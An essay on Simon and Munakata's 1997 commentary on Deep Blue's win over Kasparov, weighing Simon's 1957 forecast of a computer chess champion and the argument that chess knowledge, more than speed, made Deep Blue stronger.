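# Simon and Munakata's "AI Lessons" (1997) and Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion

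## The commentary, the match and how chess programs search

"AI Lessons" is a three-page commentary by Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata on the May 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It appeared that August in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Simon and Munakata wanted to explain why Deep Blue played so much better than it had a year earlier, and they drew some advice for artificial intelligence in general from their explanation.

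### The publication and its authors

The commentary is the second half of a two-part opinion piece, or Viewpoint, by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*. The magazine's editors asked for one contribution from each field because they wanted to know what the result meant for chess and for computer science. They wrote in their introduction that they did not aim to analyse the games or the technology. The chess half, "Still No Match for the Human Brain", is a single page by Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster (the highest title in chess below world champion) who had commented on the games for the audience in New York. He attributed the result to calculating power and Kasparov's poor preparation. "AI Lessons" follows on pages 23 to 25, with a sidebar of promising applications for AI, from weather forecasting to financial analysis.

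The ACM started the series of matches between Kasparov and Deep Blue in 1996, and its chess committee officiated at the second match.

Simon (1916–2001) took his doctorate in political science and spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was professor of computer science and psychology. He shared the 1975 Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour, with his long-time collaborator Allen Newell, and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, he also built two chess programs with colleagues that imitated the narrow, selective way people look ahead, whereas stronger programs used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge.

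Munakata was a professor of computer science at Cleveland State University. He had written a short note on the first match, "Thoughts on Deep Blue vs. Kasparov", for the July 1996 issue of the same magazine. The note is the only work that "AI Lessons" cites.

### The two matches

Kasparov first played an ancestor of Deep Blue in 1989, when he easily won two fast games against Deep Thought. The first full match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) call this the first loss by a world champion to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied the program's weaknesses, won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two, taking the match 4–2.

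The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in Manhattan, for a purse of $1.1 million. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and resigned the last after only 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3.5–2.5.

Between the matches, IBM installed new hardware that roughly doubled the machine's speed, to about 200 million positions a second. It also hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who worked full time from August 1996 on testing the program and developing its chess knowledge. IBM made both changes to the same machine in the same year, so the match result alone cannot separate their effects. Simon and Munakata set out to do so.

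Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov was still world champion after the match only because the title he had held since 1985 was not at stake. The match was an exhibition, and Kasparov called it "a friendly match" after the last game, according to Weber's *New York Times* report, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (1997). Schaeffer and Plaat add that IBM had bought its place in the match, whereas a human challenger would have had to get through a series of qualifying matches against other leading players. Alex Yermolinsky, the 1996 United States champion, nevertheless declared Deep Blue the fourteenth world champion, a view that the web page *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue* describes as a minority opinion. No later match settled the question, because IBM announced in September 1997 that it was ending the project.

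### How a chess program chooses a move

A program like Deep Blue chooses its move by working through possible continuations and comparing the resulting positions. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves, 16 with pawns and four with knights. Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 possible positions. In *How Chess AI Works*, Brain assumes 20 choices at each later move too, which gives 8,000 positions after White's second move and 160,000 after Black's. Programmers picture this as a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every move.

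One move by one player is a ply, so a search of four ply looks two moves ahead for each side. The average number of continuations at each ply is the branching factor. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts it at about 35, so twenty is too low for most of a game. With 35 continuations at each ply, a four-ply search leads to about 1.5 million final positions, and a six-ply search to about 1.8 billion. Deep Blue had an average of three minutes per move. At 200 million positions a second, it could not have examined every continuation to a depth of seven ply in that time.

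Brain puts the size of the full tree at about 10 to the power of 120, so no machine can follow it to the end of the game. The program has to stop at some depth and estimate who stands better. It does this with an evaluation function, a rule that turns a position into a numerical score. The simplest version subtracts Black's piece count from White's, so if White has eleven pieces and Black nine, the score for White is 2. A serious one gives each type of piece its own weight (a queen is worth far more than a pawn) and adds terms for such things as king safety, pawn structure and the freedom of the pieces to move. The evaluation function contains a good deal of a program's chess knowledge, meaning what it has stored about openings, the value of positions and typical patterns.

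The program then passes the scores back up the tree using a procedure called minimax. It takes the highest score among the branches when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, since a competent opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program.

Suppose the program is considering a move to which the opponent has two replies, and the program has two answers to each reply. After the first reply, the answers score 5 and 2, so the program would choose the 5. After the second, they score 6 and 1, so it would choose the 6. The opponent would choose the first reply because it leaves the program with 5 rather than 6, so the move is worth 5.

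The program does not need all four scores to find this out. Once it has established that the first reply limits it to 5 and has found an answer to the second reply worth 6, it can stop. The second reply is worth at least 6 to the program, so a sensible opponent will avoid it whatever the last answer scores. The alpha-beta method skips branches like this, which cannot change the choice of move. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw pointed out in 1958 that programs could cut down a minimax search this way, although Marsland notes that other researchers trace the idea to John McCarthy's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

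Alpha-beta greatly reduces the number of positions a program has to score, with no loss of accuracy. If *W* is the branching factor and *D* the depth in ply, a full search has to score *W* to the power of *D* final positions. For an even number of ply, Marsland gives the minimum with alpha-beta as twice *W* to the power of *D*/2, minus one. With 35 continuations per ply and a depth of four, the number falls from 1.5 million to 2,449. Reaching that minimum requires the program to try the strongest move first in every position, which no program can do reliably. But a program that orders its moves well can search almost twice as deep in the same time. This is also why Simon and Munakata could put Deep Blue's branching factor at only four or five, although an average chess position has about 35 legal moves.

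A chess program cannot take account of anything beyond the last ply it searches, however fast it runs. In a famous example, Kasparov resigned the second game of the 1997 match in a position where he could have forced a draw by checking Deep Blue's king indefinitely. Kasparov had missed the draw, and Deep Blue had allowed it because the sequence ran slightly past the depth of its search.

Chess programs can search in two broad ways. Brute-force search examines nearly all continuations to a given depth and relies on speed. Selective search follows only the continuations that rules of thumb or recognised patterns mark as promising, so it can look deeper along fewer lines but may discard a crucial move. Alpha-beta is not specific to either approach, since it discards only what provably cannot affect the result. The distinction goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in *Programming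 a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) called the exhaustive kind Type A and the selective kind Type B, and thought Type B was the way to stronger play.

Most early programmers, including Simon, agreed with him. The program Simon wrote with Newell and Shaw in 1958 used rules of thumb from chess strategy to reduce the number of moves it explored, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*. From the 1970s, faster computers gave brute-force search the advantage. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, which ran on special chess hardware, tied with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and then won the play-off convincingly. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge, and remarked that people in artificial intelligence were still slow to accept it.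 Deep Blue continued the brute-force approach, so Simon and Munakata were arguing for the importance of knowledge in the case where the success of speed seemed clearest.

### What the commentary leaves out, and what it claims

In November 1957 Simon, speaking for himself and Newell, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

Simon and Munakata do not mention this forecast or Newell in "AI Lessons", and they neither name nor answer the forecast's critics. They look back to the late 1950s only to praise Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved its play by adjusting its evaluations with experience.

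By October 1997, other people were discussing on an internet mailing list whether Deep Blue had fulfilled the forecast, 39 years after its publication instead of ten. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought it would take another few years, because a machine tuned to beat Kasparov would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship. Nothing in the text of "AI Lessons" supports reading it as Simon's contribution to that discussion. He defended the forecast elsewhere.

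Simon and Munakata openly dispute only one view, IBM's. They complain that the company "has avoided speaking of AI" and talked almost exclusively about its large parallel processor, a machine that does many calculations at once. They quote IBM's promotional literature as evidence, but the quotation only partly supports them, because it also credits "expert knowledge" in passing. They object more to IBM's publicity than to the people who built the machine, and they rely on Benjamin and Murray Campbell, an IBM researcher on the project, for evidence that Deep Blue's chess knowledge had advanced.

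Simon and Munakata also say that Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, or 100 million a second, which is half the generally used figure. Seirawan, one page earlier, gives 200 million a second, as do Schaeffer and Plaat. The lower number would fit the 1996 machine, before IBM doubled its speed. If this is a mistake, it does not affect Simon and Munakata's reasoning, which depends on the doubling and not on the absolute speed.

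Simon and Munakata argue that chess knowledge accounts for most of Deep Blue's improvement between the two matches. They calculate that doubling its speed deepened the search by only a fraction of a ply, too little to explain the change that grandmasters saw in its play. More generally, they argue that speed alone cannot solve complex problems, and that where an AI system has enough knowledge, recognising familiar kinds of situation will gradually replace brute-force search as the main tool. In their view, machines will have to learn this knowledge themselves, because programmers cannot write it all in by hand.

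## The 1957 forecast and how Simon defended it

### The Pittsburgh address

Simon made the forecast on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to improve practical decisions, such as how a factory schedules its production. Simon and Newell published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

According to extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon told his audience that their methods had so far worked mainly on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known procedure. Most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. The goal may be vague, the important factors may be verbal rather than numerical, or no workable procedure may exist. Simon argued that computers could now start on such problems using heuristics, rules of thumb that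 pick out promising options without guaranteeing a solution.

His main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and Shaw had written to find proofs for theorems in symbolic logic. He also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that handled the rudiments of chess. He warned that there were still very few successful examples, but he said that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched that of the human mind. He usually talked about the work this way. *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of his autobiography, recounts that in January 1956 he told his students that he and Newell had "invented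 a thinking machine" over the Christmas holiday.

Simon then made four predictions for the next ten years. He said that a computer would hold the world chess title, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also said that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and that one would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". His fourth prediction was that most psychological theories would be computer programs, or descriptions in words of how such programs behave. He based all four on the results he had just listed and on the pace of research.

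### The chess program behind the forecast

None of the chess programs of 1957 played well. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner the year before, on a six-by-six board. Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer used the full board and had played two games that Newell, Shaw and Simon called passable for an amateur. Their own program was still unfinished, and when they described it in print in 1958, they called it "not yet fully debugged".

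The program used goals, such as controlling the centre of the board, to select a few moves to examine. It looked at few branches after each move and played the first one that was good enough, without checking whether a better one existed. Simon called this satisficing. He thought that people and organisations make most of their decisions this way because they lack the time and information to find the best option. In *Thinking Machines*, a 1994 interview with Doug Stewart for the magazine *Omni*, Simon said that the team had wanted to explore "not how a computer could play chess, but how people played it".

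As a chess player it was poor. It played five or six recorded games, and in the last official one, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. (Simon told *Omni* that the child was "a pretty bright one".)

Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and wrote chess programs, had read the articles about the program and laughed at the forecast. In a memoir reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, which misdates the address to 1956, he explains that he "knew too much about chess" and saw nothing in the program that resembled master play, let alone championship play. It had never entered a tournament, and it showed serious weaknesses even against the opponents it had met. Berliner was right about the ten-year date because he considered how far the best programs were from master level, while Simon extrapolated from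 the fact that machines could now do this kind of thing at all.

### Bellman's and Dreyfus's objections

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell also worked, published the first attack within months, in a letter to the journal that had printed the address. Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, sarcastically advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in his own lifetime: "Never make negative predictions." He also objected to Simon's vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote his complaint that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words meant when applied to machines.

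Simon and Newell's reply, also a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), reduced the attack to three charges, that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. They also defended their vocabulary, writing that they had not explained the terms because the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This answers the complaint of vagueness but makes the claim much bolder. The Logic Theorist did find proofs, which people do by thinking, but it did nothing else, and an audience of managers and mathematicians could easily have taken the terms to cover more. Nobody could settle in 1958 whether the predictions were incorrect.

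Bellman also compared artificial intelligence to climbing a tree to get to the moon, since the climber makes steady progress only until the tree ends. Simon raised this comparison himself in 1994 and replied that the field had been progressing well for 35 years, judging by the amount of research published. That doesn't answer the objection, because a climber halfway up the tree could report the same progress. The 1997 result is a better answer, at least for chess.

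Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a longer and angrier case. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) opened with the four predictions and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality. With two years to go, he pointed out, no chess program could play even amateur chess. He also accused Simon of misleading people. He wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had said nothing in print while their program was losing, and that in 1962 Simon had published an article on checkmating combinations that gave the impression that "the chess prediction is almost realized".

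The charge of concealment is weak. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that the 1962 article was about an experiment in which people, not computers, followed a set of rules to find the combinations. Four months after the article appeared, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the play of the existing chess programs "mediocre", and Dreyfus quotes the remark a few pages later. Dreyfus had a stronger point when he said that the rules worked by looking mainly at continuous checks, which leave the opponent few legal replies. Simon conjectured that similar rules existed for a wider class of positions, but he had not found them.

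Dreyfus's deeper objection was that a good player first zeroes in on the interesting part of the board, through a background awareness he called fringe consciousness, and only then counts out moves. He thought no digital computer could do the first part. In the *Omni* interview, Simon answered this sort of argument with a small program that started from the biggest piece near the centre of the board, moved its attention to a piece that the first one attacked or defended, and repeated the process. It soon covered the important squares and almost none of the others, much as grandmasters' eyes do in their first five seconds. This shows that a simple rule can reproduce where experts look, but not that the rule would lead a program to a good move.

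Papert objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all possible computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. This turned out to be the right question for chess. Dreyfus had mocked the machines, but while his paper was in press he lost a game to Mac Hack Six, a new program from MIT, as both Papert and Simon enjoyed pointing out. Marsland describes Mac Hack Six, the state of the art when the forecast fell due in 1967, as better than every earlier program and most casual players.

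### Forty years instead of ten

Simon had several explanations for the missed date. In the 1970s he gave one to Pamela McCorduck, a friend who was writing a history of AI. She recalls in *This Could Be Important* that it was "not entirely convincing". In a chapter on chess, drafted by 1989 with the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, he conceded that the early optimism "was disappointed" and then discussed how search and knowledge contribute to strong chess.

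Simon was less contrite in the *Omni* interview of June 1994. Asked whether he backed down on his predictions, he said no. On chess, he said he had been "off by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years instead of 10. Forty years from 1957 is 1997, so he gave the correct year three years before the match. This second forecast was much easier to make, because by 1994 Deep Thought had already played Kasparov and anyone following the field could see roughly how far the machines still had to go.

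Simon's "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess" and it had not come. This defence has some merit for the first decade, when only a few groups wrote chess programs and Simon's own group, which was studying human thought, changed its program little. The effort later became considerable, but too late to help a forecast for 1967. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) describes annual computer chess tournaments and a world championship every third year, continuing until the Kasparov match. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) lists Simon and Newell among six eminent researchers who had each put "significant effort" into the subject.

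More effort would probably not have met the date anyway, because extra programmers in the 1960s could not have made up for the slower hardware. As a rough guide, if computers doubled in speed every two years, they became about 33,000 times faster between 1967 and 1997. With the branching factor of four or five that Simon and Munakata gave for Deep Blue, a machine that much slower would have searched about seven ply less deeply, or more than three moves for each side.

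The other route was the selective, human style of play that Simon favoured, which needs far less speed. Berliner spent years on it and came to think there was "really no hope" of building such a program until computers could learn from experience using neural networks. Without such learning, he thought, a programmer had to adjust by hand a mass of detail too complex for anyone to grasp. If he is right, this route needed a method that nobody had in 1957, and it is hard to say how much sooner a larger field would have found it.

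If Simon's date depended on a huge increase in effort, he should have said so when he made the forecast. Instead, he told the Pittsburgh audience that he was relying on current developments and the current speed of research. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw repeated the predictions about the theorem and the music and added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was necessary.

### The other three predictions

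Simon also told *Omni* that everything except the chess prediction "actually took place in the following ten years", apart from a possible quibble about the word "most" in the psychology prediction. This claim does not hold up well for any of the other three predictions when compared with what he said in 1957.

His evidence for the music prediction was the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which researchers at the University of Illinois had composed by computer. He played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, which was a fair way to keep prejudice against computers from affecting their judgment, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. But in 1957 he had predicted music that critics would credit with "considerable aesthetic value", which is a higher standard. He had also told the Pittsburgh audience that the Illinois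 computer was already composing and that a competent judge found the results "aesthetically interesting", so by the standard he used in 1994, the prediction had come true before he made it.

Simon also weakened his mathematical prediction when he recalled it in 1994. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He now recalled predicting only that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", and he did not name one. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics, so these were neither new nor the program's own discoveries.

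Dreyfus and Papert argued over another candidate, a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof draws a line down the middle of the triangle, but this one compares the triangle with its own mirror image. The two equal sides change places and the angle between them stays the same, so the two triangles match and the base angles are equal. According to Papert, people found this proof by working through a set of rules by hand before anyone had written the program, though a story spread that a computer had invented it. Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, around AD 300. Without a named theorem, Simon's claim for 1967 has nothing to support it. By December 2026, only the prediction's date was still open to objection. That month, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that an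 Anthropic model had found a counterexample settling that decades-old question about linear operators, and that computer proof checkers had verified a formal version.

The prediction that most theories in psychology would be computer programs by 1967 was wrong in substance. Simon could point to the General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist that he and Newell offered as a theory of human problem solving. To see whether other psychologists were following him, Gigerenzer and Goldstein went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where they might have expected to find early converts. As late as 1969 the centre was running no simulations of thought. It had a computer, but in 1965–66 the staff spent 56 of its 83 working hours a week on debugging and maintenance. The idea spread widely only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in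 the late 1970s. Simon read a draft of their work and told them that he found their account of why psychologists were so slow to take up the new tool "to be convincing". He could hardly have thought so and also believed that his prediction had come true.

### After the match

Deep Blue's victory gave Simon a better argument. Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with him in the early 1990s, reports in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon felt vindicated by the result but was disappointed that the machine had won by brute force. According to Gobet, Simon was quick to say that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error. The wait was actually 40 years, 30 more than he had forecast. Simon had a point if the question is whether machines would ever play at this level, which many people doubted in 1957. But he had been speaking to professional planners, and anyone who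 had planned around his date would have been 30 years early.

Whether the match fulfilled the forecast depends on how strictly one reads it. Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion. Deep Blue played an exhibition match and never held the title, so on a literal reading the forecast did not come true in 1997 either. The proviso about the rules could excuse this if the chess authorities would have refused to let a computer compete, but the forecast would still have failed.

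Over the years people came to remember an easier version of the forecast, in which a computer would only have to *beat* the world champion. The philosopher William Rapaport described it this way when he wrote to Simon in September 1998 to ask for a reference, and Simon did not correct him. Gobet and George Baylor, another of Simon's former students, also describe it this way. Deep Blue's match win fulfilled that version, though later than Simon had predicted. The proviso suggests that Simon cared more about playing strength than about the title, and this seems the most sensible reading. Winning one match by one point was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the strongest player in the world, but computers have since become clearly stronger than any human.

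Simon's most confident defence was his reply to Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), in which he calls the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He adds that in the equivalent position today he would make them again "for the same reasons", and then jokes in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn." The joke was fair, because in 1965, two years before the first deadline, he had claimed that within twenty years machines would be able to do any job a human could do.

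The difficulty with Simon's defence is the phrase "for the same reasons". He based his 1957 forecast on the early successes of programs that used heuristics to avoid searching through everything, but the machine that beat Kasparov searched through nearly everything it could reach. A forecast that comes true for reasons other than the forecaster's is weaker evidence of his judgement than it seems.

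When Berliner discussed the forecast with him in later years, Simon also defended it by always saying that science needed such predictions because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", and he mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. A prediction made for this purpose can succeed even if its date is wrong, as long as it makes people try harder. But Leonardo put no date on his drawings, and Simon gave his audience no hint that the ten-year figure was meant as encouragement. He presented it as what the evidence supported, so it is reasonable to judge it as a forecast.

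This defence also conflicts with the one he gave *Omni*. If the field never made the effort he expected, the forecast did not galvanise it, at least not in the decade it covered. The forecast may have had more effect on the people around him. Baylor, who wrote a program for finding checkmates under Simon's supervision in the 1960s, moved on to mental imagery for his doctorate, although he knew that Simon would have liked him to stay with chess. He writes that Simon "was stuck with his prediction". Berliner had laughed in the 1950s, but he thought that without people like Simon probably nobody would have tried to make a computer play chess in the human style.

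## The argument that knowledge, more than speed, made Deep Blue stronger

### What doubling the speed was worth

Simon and Munakata thought that doubling Deep Blue's speed had added too little search depth to explain the change in its play, so they credited chess knowledge with most of the improvement. They said that Kasparov and every grandmaster who watched the rematch had noticed the change, especially in how the machine adapted to different kinds of position.

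Simon and Munakata did not print their calculation of the extra depth, but it is short. If each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by a branching factor *b*, a program that becomes twice as fast can search log 2 / log *b* ply deeper in the same time. Their estimate of 4 to 5 for the branching factor gives between 0.50 and 0.43 ply. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that the number of positions grows about a thousandfold every four ply, which implies a branching factor of about 5.6 and an extra depth of 0.40 ply.

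In their chapter on chess, Simon and Schaeffer put the value of an extra ply at about 100 rating points. Ratings express playing strength as a number, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them. Doubling the speed was therefore worth 40 to 50 points:

| Branching factor | Extra depth (ply) | Rating gain | Expected score against a previously equal opponent |
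|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 50 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 43 | 56% |
| 5.6 | 0.40 | 40 | 56% |

The disagreement over Deep Blue's absolute speed makes little difference to this argument, because even a fourfold increase in speed between the matches would have deepened the search by no more than one ply. Hsu confirms the usual figure of 200 million positions a second. Murray Campbell, the IBM researcher Simon and Munakata relied on, later gave a range of 100 to 200 million for the 1997 machine in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017). Simon and Munakata's figure of 100 million could therefore be right, though the Deep Blue team had given about the same figure for the 1996 machine.

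The match scores seem to support the argument. Deep Blue scored two points out of six in 1996 and three and a half in 1997. By the standard rating formula, it played about 120 rating points below Kasparov's level in the first match and about 60 above it in the second. Faster hardware would explain only about a quarter of that improvement.

Six games are far too few to show how much of the improvement came from speed, however, so Simon and Munakata needed evidence about how the machine worked. If Kasparov had won the last game of the rematch instead of losing it after a blunder in the opening, the improvement would shrink from about 180 points to about 60, and the extra speed could explain most of it. Hsu gives Deep Blue's 1997 performance as about 2875, against Kasparov's rating of about 2815, but warns readers not to take the figure too seriously.

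### What Deep Blue knew

Simon and Munakata attributed three forms of chess knowledge to Deep Blue: a large opening book, the ability to score positions at the end of its search, and the ability to adjust that scoring to the type of position. They inferred much of this from the games and hedged it with words like "probably" and "appears". Deep Blue's builders confirm most of it.

Deep Blue's opening book was a store of moves that let it begin the game without calculating. Simon and Munakata guessed that the book held tens of thousands of game trees, comparable to what Kasparov knew. Campbell says that grandmasters helped the team choose the openings. Schaeffer and Plaat also noticed how much work had gone into them but were not surprised, because anyone could by then buy compact discs with hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games. The preparation mattered because openings had been a weakness.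 In 1996 Kasparov slightly changed the order of a well-known opening sequence, and the machine could not relate the new position to the similar ones in its database. It had to start calculating and found no good plan.

The scoring had become very elaborate. Hsu's chip assigned values to pinned and trapped pieces, pawn structure, control of squares and much else. For a king that had not yet castled (the move that shelters it on one side of the board), the chip calculated three safety scores, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre. It then combined them according to how easy castling would be and which square was safest. Nielsen, a scientist and writer, says the whole evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features. Campbell says that part of the improvement after 1996 came from detecting and scoring more patterns in a position.

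Simon and Munakata considered the third form perhaps the most important. Their example was a bishop that might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. Hsu's design worked this way. One circuit tracked the pieces left on the board and used the result to scale other parts of the score, including the importance of king safety.

Nielsen quotes a more specific case from a paper by Campbell, Hsu and Joseph Hoane. A rook is strong on a column with no pawns in its way. If the pawn blocking a rook might soon leave the column by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus it gave for an open column. The three builders write that this rule was "of critical importance" in the second game of 1997, the one that most impressed the grandmasters.

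People put nearly all of this knowledge in by hand. According to Campbell, the grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses, then worked out with the team what each weakness was and whether they could fix it. They could not fix some weaknesses because part of the program was built into the chip. For the 1997 chip, Hsu made the weight of each feature adjustable from software, and the team changed weights between rematch games. This complicates Simon and Munakata's evidence, because some of the variety grandmasters saw over the six games may have come from people adjusting the program overnight rather than from the machine recognising different kinds of position.

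### Was the search becoming more selective?

Simon and Munakata also suggested that Deep Blue might be using its extra speed to recognise more sophisticated patterns, which would let it search more selectively. This is the weakest part of their description. Three weeks after the 1996 match, the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Scientific American (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*) that the machine looked at all possible moves up to 12 ply and at others further down. Hsu also gives about 12 ply for the ordinary search in 1997, with forcing lines extended to about 40. Forcing lines leave the opponent few sensible replies, as in a series of checks.

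The two figures are round, but they fit the calculation that depth barely changed. They also show that Deep Blue searched nearly exhaustively and was selective mainly in what it added to that search, whereas a human player leaves almost everything out. Hsu mentions one clear exception, which is that the 1997 chip could discard irrelevant moves in the last few ply before the search entered its final stage.

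In that final stage, called quiescence search, a program follows captures and other forcing moves until the position settles down, so it does not count pieces halfway through an exchange. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched a program that lacked it but searched four ply deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, while four more ply of ordinary search can multiply it by a thousand.

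So a better search method can strengthen a program far more than a faster machine can, and such a method is not obviously chess knowledge. Simon and Munakata's choice between speed and knowledge leaves little room for it. They counted Deep Blue's ability to adjust its search as part of its knowledge of positions. That label is reasonable for a rule about pawns and rooks, but harder to defend for a general method of deciding when to stop calculating. Deep Blue's builders did not say in their accounts how much of the 1997 improvement came from changes to the search.

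### The builders' priorities, and a better test

Hsu's article supports Simon and Munakata more strongly than anything in their own commentary. He originally wanted to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. But in 1996, Kasparov was level with the program after four games and then won the last two easily by exploiting its weaknesses. Hsu concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough. His first aim then became to fit as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto the chip, with speed second. The team could have made the 1997 machine two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they spent the effort on chess knowledge instead.

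Hsu argues that knowledge matters more in a match than in a tournament. His slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, describe the earlier Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. An opponent who plays the same program repeatedly can find a gap in its knowledge and keep exploiting it. In 1984 David Levy, an international master (one rank below grandmaster), beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 this way, although Hsu considered the two comparable in playing strength. The average value of an extra ply does not capture this weakness, because a deeper search may not close the gap.

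Hsu also reports something close to a controlled experiment. In early 1997 a fault and a reduced clock rate left one of the new chips running at 7 to 14 per cent of normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on an ordinary PC. The team played it against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu calculated with about 95 per cent confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger.

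With speed roughly equal, the difference had to come from the quality of the evaluation and the search. At 100 points per ply, 200 points corresponds to two extra ply, which would otherwise require a machine 16 to 25 times as fast. The test does not measure the improvement between the matches, because the opponents were commercial programs and not the 1996 Deep Blue. Hsu also says the result has no bearing on real playing strength, because his chips kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the other programs. Still, it shows that knowledge and search design could add several times as much strength as doubling the speed.

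### The comparison with human players

Simon and Munakata found it especially interesting that people have the same three kinds of chess knowledge and use them to choose good moves after very little search, which they put at no more than 1,000 branches. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist whose work on chess players inspired Simon's, had found that even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 360 million times as many.

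De Groot also found that the best players searched about as many continuations as weaker ones, and about as deeply. Their advantage had to lie elsewhere, and a memory experiment suggested where. Players look at a position from a real game for about five seconds and then try to rebuild it from memory. As Chase and Simon (1973) describe, masters were very good at this, and the ability dropped sharply below master level. But when the experimenters scattered the same number of pieces at random, the masters did no better than anyone else. They did not have better memories in general. They recognised arrangements of pieces that they had met before, and Simon thought that the same recognition brought good moves to mind. (The master in Chase and Simon's own experiments was Hans Berliner, who had laughed at the 1957 forecast.)

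Later research has qualified both findings. Strong players have a small but reliable advantage even with random positions. The weaker players in most of de Groot's comparisons were candidate masters, who were already good, and later studies of other players found differences in search. Simon and Gobet offered new evidence for recognition in 1996 from Kasparov's games. They judged that his play suffered only slightly when he faced four to eight members of a national team at once, with much less time for each move. Other psychologists criticised that study.

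Even if Simon was right about people, the comparison with Deep Blue is limited, because a master's knowledge takes the place of search, while Deep Blue's mostly scored positions that an enormous search had already reached. Simon and Munakata accepted that the machine's basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human" and that it remained far behind people in recognising patterns.

### Can a style of play reveal knowledge?

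The commentary relies heavily on grandmasters' observations, which Simon had already given a reason to distrust. In their chapter, he and Schaeffer noted that a deeper search makes a program look more knowledgeable than it is. A program that cannot recognise a weak pawn may still play the right move because it has calculated far enough to win the pawn, and this looks like judgement to someone watching.

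Kasparov made this mistake in 1996. In the first game Deep Blue gave up a pawn with no obvious way of winning it back, and Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that the machine had calculated that it would recover the pawn six moves later, so by its calculation the move was not a sacrifice.

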